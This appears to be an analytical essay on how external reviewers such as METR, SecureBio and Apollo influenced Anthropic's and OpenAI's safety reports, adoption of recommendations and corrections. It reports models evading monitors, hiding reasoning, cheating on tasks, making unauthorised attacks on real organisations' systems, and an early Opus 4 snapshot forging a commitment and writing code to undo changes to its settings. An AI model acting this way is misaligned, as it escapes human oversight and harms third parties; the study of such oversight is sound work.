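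Several of the six remaining significant issues were harder to fix. METR expected the model to recognise that Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial, and thought readers could learn little from the results unless Anthropic measured how often this happened and how it affected behaviour. METR also wanted direct measurements of how well the model could reason without revealing its reasoning, under conditions that would bring out its full ability. Anthropic could hardly have done this work in the six days between METR's draft review and the revised report, though METR had been asking questions since 11 February.

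One of the remaining significant issues looks much easier to resolve. Anthropic had listed the assumptions that must hold for its assessment to cover later models. METR wanted it to add that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale in a way that gave the model more opportunity for sabotage than it had at Anthropic. METR points out that Anthropic had included this assumption in the 2025 report, but it was still missing on 3 March. Adding it would have taken only one sentence, so lack of time is not a good explanation. Anthropic may have disagreed with METR, or it may no longer have been confident that the assumption was true.

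The counts also don't show partial changes. Anthropic had argued that copies of Claude could pass harmful messages to each other only in plain text, which people and automatic monitors could check. METR objected that a message might look harmless to a person but still corrupt a model, and that a message able to corrupt one copy might also corrupt the copy monitoring it. By the second review, METR had dropped the first objection but kept the second, so it still counted one minor issue.

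METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which had nothing to do with the revisions. METR said it would otherwise have been less confident. Its agreement in March therefore does not show that the revised report was convincing by itself.

### Objections that METR dropped after private answers

METR withdrew or downgraded some of its objections even though Anthropic had not changed its report. Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR marked where an answer changed its assessment.

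| METR's objection | What happened | Who changed position |
|---|---|---|
| The argument about training covers only reinforcement learning. | METR removed the issue after Anthropic revised the report. | Anthropic |
| Anthropic does not explain why the model now refuses less often to help with AI safety research. | Anthropic explained the cause in private, and METR withdrew the issue. | METR |
| Anthropic could check whether the model writes down its reasoning when it decides to cheat on impossible tasks. | Anthropic replied that the model generally does, and METR withdrew the issue. | METR |
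| Anthropic gives too little information about its check for tasks that reward power-seeking. | Anthropic shared more results, and METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. | METR |
| Anthropic calls one test unreliable but does not report the model's score. | Anthropic told METR that the score was low, and later added information to the report. | METR, then Anthropic |
| The list of assumptions leaves out other developers' use of Claude. | METR kept the issue. | Neither |

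The test in the fifth row looked for a model that misbehaves so rarely that the developer never catches it in testing. Anthropic said it had no confidence in the results because it had not managed to bring out the model's full ability. METR wanted to see the score anyway. METR first marked this objection as resolved by private correspondence, then removed it after Anthropic added information to the 3 March version.

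These exchanges complicate the comparison because METR had already taken most of the private answers into account in its first review. The list of 8 significant and 15 minor issues is therefore not METR's initial reaction to the report. In the 2025 case, METR did not publish the earlier list, so readers cannot tell which objections Anthropic addressed by revising the report and which, if any, it addressed with a private answer.

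A developer's private answer can also give a reviewer new doubts. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting a monitor's attention. Opus 4.6 had done significantly better on it than earlier models, but Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to evade monitoring, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

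Readers have to rely on METR's account for most of this, because Anthropic did not include the information in its report. But METR's review does make some facts public. Anthropic had written only that its check for power-seeking failed to run on a "small minority" of tasks. METR disclosed that the figure was 4%, and added that Anthropic had done a basic human review of the unchecked tasks and that they did not seem more worrying than the rest.

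### A review of edits that Anthropic had yet to make

METR used the two-version format again for the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, but this time it wrote the second review before it had a revised text. Anthropic was running out of tests that could show that Opus 4.6 was unable to automate AI research. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.613. If the score had been below 0.6, Anthropic would have ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. On another set, the model reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks.

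Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. They were to assume improvements in the model's tools and scaffolding, the software that helps a model carry out long tasks. In its summary of the result, Anthropic said that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

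Five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Three had said the model would likely reach this level, and two had thought it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because the original answer was "clearly" about something else.

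METR rated this a significant issue and proposed a more accurate summary: one participant did not directly answer, and the other 15 put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up. METR also noted, as a minor issue, that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding but Anthropic left that word out of the report. Staff who doubt that modest improvements would let a model replace a researcher might think that larger ones would, so the omission made the result sound stronger than it was.

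The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic shared a private document with more of its evidence. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent Anthropic two finished reviews. The original review covers the report as it stood that day. The updated review removes both issues because METR assumes that Anthropic will disclose the missing answer and insert the word "modest".

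METR's rating of how Anthropic presented its evidence therefore improved before Anthropic had published any correction. In the summary of the updated review, METR says it had no issues with the presentation, and a footnote gives the assumption about the missing answer. A reader who skipped the footnote could easily think Anthropic had already made the correction.

Even if Anthropic made both edits, they would change only the wording and the account of the evidence. If the missing answer had been "yes", only 1 participant in 16, or about 6%, would have thought that the model met the threshold. METR kept four significant and three minor issues, and the significant ones pose a greater problem for Anthropic's argument:

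- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box.
- METR doubted that staff could judge the effects of AI on their own work accurately, based on its experience of running controlled trials on the subject with software developers.
- AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction.
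- Anthropic assumed that automated AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely but wanted an explicit argument, preferably with evidence.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's rating of "very low" if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. METR says it would probably have asked for much more information and graded some issues critical if the answers were not reassuring enough. It agreed with the rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. A lack of critical issues in a review can therefore reflect what the reviewer knows from other sources, as well as the quality of the developer's argument.

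METR also recommended that future surveys use a larger sample, more neutral wording and finer answer options. Anthropic could follow this advice only in later reports.

### Whether Anthropic amended the public reports

When METR (2026) published the reviews of the sabotage report, it expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the content of the 3 March version, though not necessarily its exact wording. In its announcement on the automated research section, METR (2026) expected the update to resemble the changes it had anticipated. In both cases it promised a further review if the published changes affected its opinion. Neither announcement includes a later note that Anthropic had made the update.

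No amended version of either report appears to be public. The copy of the Risk Report on Anthropic's website still contains Anthropic's sentence about the survey, with no mention of the missing answer, and the word "modest" is still absent. The copy of the sabotage report still contains the passage on reinforcement learning. Neither document has a change log, although Anthropic keeps one for the Opus 4.6 system card, where it recorded correcting a test score from 70.7% to 70.6%.

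On the available evidence, METR's objections changed a private version of the sabotage report but neither public text. METR's review made the survey correction public. Anthropic may have posted amended copies elsewhere or decided to make the corrections in its next report.

METR made this discrepancy visible by publishing both versions of each review and recommending the original to readers. If it had published only the second versions, readers would have seen fewer objections than the public reports warranted and would have had no way to know that some were missing.

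### Why outsiders can rarely make this comparison

Every case METR has documented lacks at least one document needed for a full comparison. The next table includes the research paper that OpenAI published with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which METR reviewed in 2025.

| Case | Text before review | Reviewer's comments on it | Text after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Private | Private, apart from the number of issues and a few details | Public |
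| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Public, with redactions | Public | Apparently not public |
| Automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report | Public | Public | Apparently not public |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss paper | Confidential | Public in part | Public |

METR could quote freely from the two 2026 reports because Anthropic had already published them. When a reviewer sees a report before publication, the draft usually belongs to the developer, and a confidentiality agreement limits what the reviewer can reveal about it.

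OpenAI enforced such a limit in the gpt-oss case. METR had recommended that the company publish and justify clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it made these decisions through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them.

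When METR wrote about OpenAI's response to this recommendation, it originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI, which had the right to approve METR's post before publication, asked METR to delete the mention because OpenAI considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR complied and disclosed the deletion in a footnote, adding that its conclusions had not changed.

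The footnote shows that the draft and the published paper differed in some way relevant to the recommendation, but not how. OpenAI might have added an explanation of its criteria, removed one, or made a small wording change. These possibilities have very different implications for METR's influence, and the deleted passage might have shown readers which one occurred.

Developers can have good reasons to keep drafts private. A draft may contain trade secrets, details that would help someone misuse a model, or mistakes the staff would have caught anyway. Employees might also write less candidly if they expected outsiders to read every version. But a reviewer can describe how its objections changed without publishing the draft. In its second review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR listed each objection it had removed and quoted none of Anthropic's replacement text.

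## Counting recommendations adopted and declined

A developer can show how it responded to a review without publishing its drafts, by listing the recommendations it received and its answer to each. OpenAI partly did this in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight (freely downloadable) model. METR, one of the reviewers, later published its own count of what OpenAI had done with METR's advice, so readers can check OpenAI's account against METR's.

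### What the reviewers examined

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it or add safeguards. OpenAI therefore wanted to know, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, whether an attacker could retrain it until it crossed the High threshold in biology or hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one copy on biology problems with a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. They assumed that the attacker had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

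OpenAI concluded that neither copy reached the High threshold. The biology copy beat o3, an older OpenAI model below that threshold, on only one of the company's own biology tests, by one point. The hacking copy also scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received a draft paper about tests on a different model, o4-mini, and had a one-hour question session with its authors. According to METR, OpenAI took the reviewers' recommendations into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b. The reviewers could therefore influence the tests before they produced results, but the draft contained no finding about gpt-oss-120b to compare with the final one.

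### OpenAI's list

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the equivalent of a system card for this release, reports that the company received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. Reviewers had marked 12 of the 22 as high-urgency, and OpenAI acted on 9 of those.

An appendix describes the changes in ten entries. OpenAI added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. It also explained how it calculated human experts' scores, and separated the questions a model refused from those it got wrong. One entry covers both the criteria for High and the use of a particular test, so it may account for two of the 11 recommendations.

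OpenAI declined the other 11 but describes only three of them, all high-urgency. Readers don't know what the remaining eight were or why OpenAI declined them. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had recorded the items it adopted and given reasons for those it did not. METR confirms that it received reasons, so OpenAI may have explained the other eight in private.

"Adopted" also covers different amounts of work. OpenAI lists as implemented a request to define what attackers with few resources could do, although it left estimates of their costs for later. Advice about scaffolding appears on both the adopted and declined lists because OpenAI tried choosing the best of several attempts in its hacking tests but declined to apply a similar method to every test. If the reviewers had combined the two pieces of scaffolding advice into one recommendation, OpenAI could have reported it as adopted,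 declined or partly adopted.

### Two counts of METR's recommendations

METR sorted its 17 recommendations by type and urgency. Most concerned either elicitation (drawing out the model's full ability) or additional tests. The next table shows how many METR considers implemented. The figures for less urgent items are METR's totals minus its high-urgency figures.

| Type of recommendation | High-urgency | Less urgent | All |
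|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

METR also writes that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The most likely explanation is METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR lists as only partly addressed. Neither organisation says this is the reason for the difference.

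METR attributes the figure of 9 to the model card, but neither the web version nor the PDF that OpenAI published on the day of the release gives a separate figure for METR. Both give only the combined total of 11 out of 22. Subtracting METR's figures from that total produces an impossible result:

| | Recommendations | High-urgency | Adopted | High-urgency and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, by OpenAI's count | 22 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
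| METR, with the criteria request counted as adopted | 17 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Remainder for SecureBio and Kang | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

SecureBio and Kang cannot have made six high-urgency recommendations if they made only five in total. One possible explanation that fits the figures is that SecureBio or Kang repeated a recommendation that METR considered less urgent but marked it high-urgency, and that OpenAI adopted it and counted it once. SecureBio and Kang would then have made five recommendations that METR had not made, all high-urgency, of which OpenAI adopted two. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by naming the reviewer behind each recommendation.

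### How the counting rule changes the rate

Depending on what a reader counts, OpenAI adopted anything from a fifth of the advice to all of it.

| What the reader counts | Adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, by OpenAI's count | 11 of 22 | 50% |
| All reviewers, high-urgency only | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| All reviewers, less urgent only | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| METR's recommendations, by the count METR attributes to OpenAI | 9 of 17 | 53% |
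| METR's recommendations, by METR's count | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| The same, with half credit for the criteria request | 8.5 of 17 | 50% |
| METR's high-urgency recommendations | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| The same, with full credit for the criteria request | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| METR's less urgent recommendations | 3 of 11 | 27% |

A reader could instead give every recommendation some weight but count the high-urgency ones more heavily. If each of those counts w times as much as a less urgent one, METR's table gives

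adoption rate = (5w + 3) / (6w + 11)

The adoption rate is 47% when all recommendations count equally, 57% when high-urgency ones count twice as much as the others (w = 2), and 68% when they count five times as much (w = 5). The rate stays below 83%, the figure for high-urgency recommendations alone, however large w becomes. No value of w is objectively right, and a developer that wanted to look responsive could choose a high one after seeing the results.

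Urgency is also a poor measure of how much a recommendation could affect the risk conclusion. One of METR's high-urgency requests was for OpenAI to state its assumptions about attackers with few resources, which OpenAI could do by editing the paper. Additional tests might have revealed a new danger, but METR considered five of them less urgent, and OpenAI adopted only one of those five.

Adoption rates are even harder to compare between reviews. A reviewer can raise the rate by splitting an easy request into four, or lower it by adding requests the developer is sure to refuse. Reviewers can also disagree with each other, as they did over the test that mattered most for biology.

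### The reasons for declining advice

The test was ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions in OpenAI's version. Each question describes a laboratory protocol with a serious mistake and the failed result, then asks how to fix the procedure. METR gave the test special attention because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not scored above experts. A model's score on it might decide whether OpenAI rated the model High.

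METR asked OpenAI to check the ProtocolQA test for errors and justify its use. A reviewer OpenAI doesn't name recommended dropping the test from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined outright, explaining that the test gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. This recommendation probably came from SecureBio or Kang, because METR says OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of its high-urgency requests.

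Dropping ProtocolQA, which OpenAI declined to do, could have affected the finding more than most of the advice OpenAI adopted. Every model OpenAI tested on ProtocolQA scored below the median expert's 42%. Without that result, the main evidence that gpt-oss-120b was worse than experts at troubleshooting would have come from TroubleshootingBench, a test OpenAI introduced in the same paper. OpenAI's reason for keeping ProtocolQA is sensible, since a model that can't correct a faulty protocol is less useful to a novice. But keeping it also preserved one of the strongest arguments for the rating that allowed the release.

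OpenAI also gave reasons for declining two other high-urgency recommendations:

- **Choosing the best of several attempts in every test.** OpenAI had already done some experiments of this kind and expected little gain from repeating all its tests. Wallace and colleagues report that, in hacking, none of the extra elicitation methods they tried improved scores by more than four percentage points. They found no gain in biology from having several copies answer a question and taking the most common answer, which is a related but different method. The published results therefore support OpenAI's reason better for hacking than for biology.
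- **Combining open and closed models.** An attacker could use a stronger closed model until it refused, then turn to an open model for the missing steps. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to measure how much the open model would add. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little about real attacks. This is a good objection to running the comparison on those questions, but the danger remains unmeasured.

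### The request for clear criteria

METR wanted OpenAI to publish its criteria for High, including which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI says in the appendix that it "clarified the preparedness criteria" and kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. METR credits OpenAI with explaining that ProtocolQA measures the ability to detect errors, which its other tests don't measure. But METR found no clear criteria in the published paper.

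In OpenAI's results for another biology test, a model could pass or fail depending on which expert score OpenAI used as its threshold. The test consists of multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. All the models beat 63%, the score at the 80th percentile of individual experts, but none beat 80%, the score that experts reached when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question.

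For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI disclosed an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among experts. But readers still can't tell how many tests a model must pass to be rated High, or whether good safeguards can compensate for a high score.

If OpenAI set its undisclosed internal thresholds before the tests and did not change them, they would constrain the company, but nobody outside it can confirm whether it did so. METR suggested that OpenAI could share concrete thresholds with the public or external reviewers before each round of tests and update them regularly as tests change.

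### What reviewers could not recommend

Besides setting the limit of 14 business days, OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and relied on data it could obtain. These rules kept the review practical shortly before a release, but they also excluded advice that might have mattered more. For example, the High threshold in biology is based on how much a model helps novices. A laboratory trial would measure this more directly than a written test, but it would hardly fit into 14 business days.

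Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their experiments that would probably also take longer to fix. Their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were simple. The researchers also did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker with more time might get better results.

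METR was also not asked to consider a company with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate purposes and then releases the new version to everyone. METR judged whether OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds were clear, but not whether they were valid. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had allowed advice on safeguards. METR made one low-priority suggestion of this kind, which was among those it did not count as implemented.

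A narrow scope can make a developer look more responsive. Suppose a reviewer has 30 ideas, but the rules exclude 13 of them. If the developer adopts 8 of the remaining 17, its published adoption rate is 47%, but it has acted on only 27% of the reviewer's 30 ideas. METR does not say how many ideas it left out.

The reviewers were supposed to submit only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within the 14-day limit, so lack of time is also a weaker excuse for declining any one of them. OpenAI may still have been unable to carry out all of them at once.

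### Did the advice change the tests or the finding?

OpenAI and METR agree that the review changed the tests. OpenAI says the feedback led to changes in the final fine-tuning process, and METR checked the published paper against its high-urgency recommendations. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, so the two accounts are not fully independent. But OpenAI approved the account with METR's complaint about the criteria in it, which suggests that METR could still report shortcomings in OpenAI's work.

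The evidence is weaker for individual changes. METR recommended training gpt-oss-120b on material closer to ProtocolQA. OpenAI then had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained the model to find them. In the model card, OpenAI credits this change to the reviewers. Wallace and colleagues give a different reason, which is that in their first experiments the model was furthest behind experts at finding errors in protocols. Both accounts could be true, but if the second is, OpenAI might have added the data without the recommendation.

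TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI lists as a response to the review, raises the same doubt. To build it, experts with doctorates wrote out more than 100 protocols from their own laboratory work, and OpenAI selected 52 after quality checks. Twelve experts then took the test to set a human baseline. This is a lot of work for 14 business days, so OpenAI may have started before the reviewers sent their advice. If so, the benchmark would count as an adopted recommendation even though the review did not cause it.

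Most of the elicitation advice was meant to help the model score as high as possible. OpenAI rated the model below High even with these improvements. Without them, the model would probably have scored the same or lower, so the extra training made the finding more credible but is unlikely to have changed it.

The corrections to ProtocolQA worked in the opposite direction. METR reports that an earlier version of the test overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. The uncorrected test could have put gpt-oss-120b above the threshold, and then the review would have helped lower the rating to below High. This seems unlikely, because o3 had not beaten the experts on ProtocolQA when METR made its recommendations, and the retrained gpt-oss-120b did worse than o3 on the final version. Ruling it out would require the retrained model's score on the uncorrected test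 and OpenAI's internal threshold, neither of which is in the paper or the model card.

The list also does not show how the advice affected the people who made the decision. Wallace and colleagues say their paper does not make the final determination of risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received METR's recommendations and found that the model was below High, but OpenAI does not say whether the group discussed the recommendations or would have decided differently without them.

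### Whether other developers have published such lists

OpenAI controls what goes into an account like this. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it has the final say over its system cards, although it shows outside evaluators any summary of their work before publication. In November 2025, it said it hoped to use reviews of test methods more widely.

No frontier developer appears to have published a later list of advice it declined, though the long system cards and risk reports of 2026 could contain one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report what claim they tested, which tools and budget the model had, and how they checked for cheating, but it does not ask developers to report which advice they rejected. METR (2026) published its recommendations for Anthropic's staff surveys, so readers can look for them in later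 reports, but a reviewer's list cannot explain why the developer declined any of them.

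## Errors corrected and models changed after a reviewer stepped in

Reviewers can influence a developer in ways that a list of their recommendations would miss. The developer's staff may recheck a fact after a reviewer asks about it, or find something they had missed when a reviewer requests documents. Anthropic and its reviewers have described several cases in which a correction or a change to a model followed events like these. A reader can use the order of events to judge whether the reviewer could have caused the change, and then look for other explanations.

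### A wrong answer about training

Claude Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's monitoring software checks this text for signs of bad intentions. This works only if training has not taught the model to keep such intentions out of the text. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a plan to cheat, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and stop writing about it. Someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell which happened.

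METR began reviewing Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report on 20 August. It asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that the models had received no direct penalty for reasoning about scheming, deception or reward hacking. Anthropic replied that the training pressure on the written reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report before finishing it on 26 October.

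In the final version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that its training had probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It added that internal miscommunications on the subject "became clear only in response to questions from METR".

In process-tracing terms, that admission is close to a smoking gun. Anthropic had little reason to invent a mistake and credit an outsider with exposing it. The word "only" also rules out Anthropic's internal review team, which was examining the same draft and is the most obvious rival explanation for other changes to it. Someone at Anthropic might still have found the mistake later. The system card for a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, describes how Anthropic had dealt with pressure on the reasoning of three models, including Opus 4. Staff might have noticed the mistake while writing that passage, although METR's questions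 may have been the reason they wrote it.

METR also checked Anthropic's answers by interviewing staff who hadn't seen them, though it managed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Such interviews could catch a company giving reviewers answers its employees know to be false, but they are less likely to reveal a mistake the employees share. METR's request for details worked better here because it led Anthropic to look again at the training.

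#### Why the conclusion stood

Anthropic still rated the risk as very low but not negligible, and METR still agreed. Anthropic's argument relied less on the model's reasoning being honest than on the model being bad at deception. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task unnoticed, Opus 4 succeeded in 26% of attempts when it could think privately. It never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task there even after Anthropic had told it not to. Whatever pressure the training had applied, the model had not learned to keep a complicated plan out of its reasoning.

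METR thought simpler secrets might be different. It kept its objection that the model might have learned to leave misaligned goals out of its reasoning, and said Anthropic's correction, which admitted limited training pressure, was a reason to take this objection more seriously. METR said the disagreement slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion, but did not think it led to a significant risk of sabotage.

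The correction changed the report's evidence and argument but not its rating. Anthropic says the edits it made after 20 August, in response to METR and its internal reviewers, mostly clarified the existing situation and did not introduce new safeguards.

#### Whether METR also changed how Anthropic trains models

Anthropic also wrote that "our work with METR helped accelerate some changes in our practices". It had moved away from this kind of training pressure in the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, though it had no strict policy against it. METR had suggested in an earlier version of its review that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on the models' reasoning. Bowman and colleagues add that the training changes supported by the review aimed to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

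The evidence that METR influenced these changes is weaker than the evidence that it influenced the correction of the report. Anthropic says only that METR helped speed up the changes, which suggests that Anthropic would have made at least some of them anyway. Anthropic released both newer models before the report was final, and may have decided how to train them before METR asked its question. Without the date of that decision, readers can't tell whether METR brought the changes forward by a week or by a year. This could matter because Anthropic would have used the old method on any model it trained in the meantime.

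### An incident found while gathering files for METR

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the transcripts of its own hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 141,006 test runs, there were three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

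Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the original search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap while assembling transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation.

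| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident. |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its transcripts and stops all its hacking tests. |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents. |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes them and says it is discussing an outside review with METR. |
| August | Anthropic assembles transcripts for METR, discovers that the search missed some, and finds a fourth incident in them. |
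| 31 August | Anthropic is still planning the review with METR. |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the fourth incident and a much wider search, and says it has signed an agreement with METR. |

The idea that METR's findings exposed the fourth incident fails a hoop test, because METR did not yet have any findings when the incident was discovered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, still described METR's review as something the company was planning.

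The discovery came from preparing for review. A team looking for incidents may stop once it has searched the files it knows about. Before it can give an outsider all the relevant transcripts, it has to work out which ones exist, and this can reveal that an earlier search was incomplete. METR's skill and independence played no part at this stage, so an auditor or a court that demanded the same files might have had the same effect. A developer can benefit from this preparation even if the reviewer finds nothing or never starts work.

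Anticipation effects usually leave no public trace, but here Anthropic's July announcement had already given a count of three, which readers could compare with the later count of four. The announcement is therefore a substitute, though only a rough one, for Y(0), the conclusion without any prospect of review. Anthropic was already talking to METR by then, and the prospect of a review may have made even the first search more careful.

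#### What the fourth incident changed

The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had previously said that the earliest incidents dated from April, so its tests had been reaching real systems for about three months longer than it had thought. Anthropic did not know about the incident when it published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February, so the report could not have taken it into account. After a preliminary assessment, Anthropic did not consider the incident more severe than the other three. It notified the affected organisations.

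Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and logs from AI agents working under other agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

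This result gives readers more reason to believe that Anthropic has found the most serious incidents, but it partly depends on Claude's ability to recognise misbehaviour by other Claude models. In separate tests, Anthropic found that some monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because they wrongly concluded from its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. The wider search did find that incident, but it may have missed others for the same reason.

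#### Other possible causes

Anthropic started searching because of OpenAI's disclosure, not because of METR. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute gave it another reason to look harder by reporting that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic says it found the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR. That is the best explanation of when and how it found them, although Anthropic was also studying the incidents in detail and might have found them through that work. METR's connection to the wider search is less direct, because Anthropic says it broadened the search after finding the fourth incident.

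Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude appeared to believe that the systems it attacked were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what the model had written. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuit of their task.

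This revision was arguably more important than the addition of a fourth incident, because it placed more of the blame on the models. But METR's influence on it is much less clear, since Anthropic attributes the new explanation to its own further analysis. For example, Anthropic edited the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident to make it more obvious that the internet was real, then reran the model from that point. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic may have done this work more carefully because METR would read the same transcripts, but nothing in its account indicates that.

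### Weaknesses found while writing a risk report

Preparing a written argument for reviewers can also reveal gaps in a developer's safeguards. At the end of its 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic listed projects it had identified while compiling the report:

- Anthropic could use an automated monitor to check most internal use of its models. If the monitor could also stop a model in the middle of a dangerous action, Anthropic thought it might reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten.
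- Researchers could add monitoring tools to experimental AI agents with only trivial changes to their code. Such agents often had more freedom and less supervision than Anthropic's standard tools, and the company estimated that this project might cut the risk by as much as half.
- Staff could inspect samples of the data used in the last stages of training and keep a permanent record showing that the model had learned from the same data they had inspected.

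Bowman and colleagues say one purpose of the exercise was to spot gaps in Anthropic's safety strategy, so the list is partly a result the company intended. Writing the report might have produced the list without any outside review. METR's influence is hard to separate from this because a few of its staff had commented informally on early drafts. Some of the work was already under way. For example, Anthropic was expanding its automated review of code changes and had piloted more realistic tests on its newer models. The list shows that the exercise helped Anthropic identify possible safeguards, but readers would need later evidence to know which ones it adopted.

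OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring around the time METR tested it in 2026. The timing alone does not show whether OpenAI did so to prepare for the test, in response to the results, or for unrelated reasons.

### Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Apollo placed the snapshot in invented situations where deception would help it achieve a goal. In one, the snapshot forged a "legally binding" company commitment and wrote programs to restore its preferred settings if anyone changed them. Errors in the plan would probably have made it fail.

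Apollo reported that the snapshot of Opus 4 it tested engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. It did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe through deception, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either publicly or internally. Anthropic printed this advice in the Opus 4 system card and released a version of the model that had received more safety training.

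#### What Anthropic already knew

Anthropic said that Apollo's findings largely matched what it had already observed. In its own tests, early snapshots of the model had obeyed clearly harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up a model before a conversation. One snapshot, told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic thought this excessive obedience explained most of Apollo's results, since most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost".

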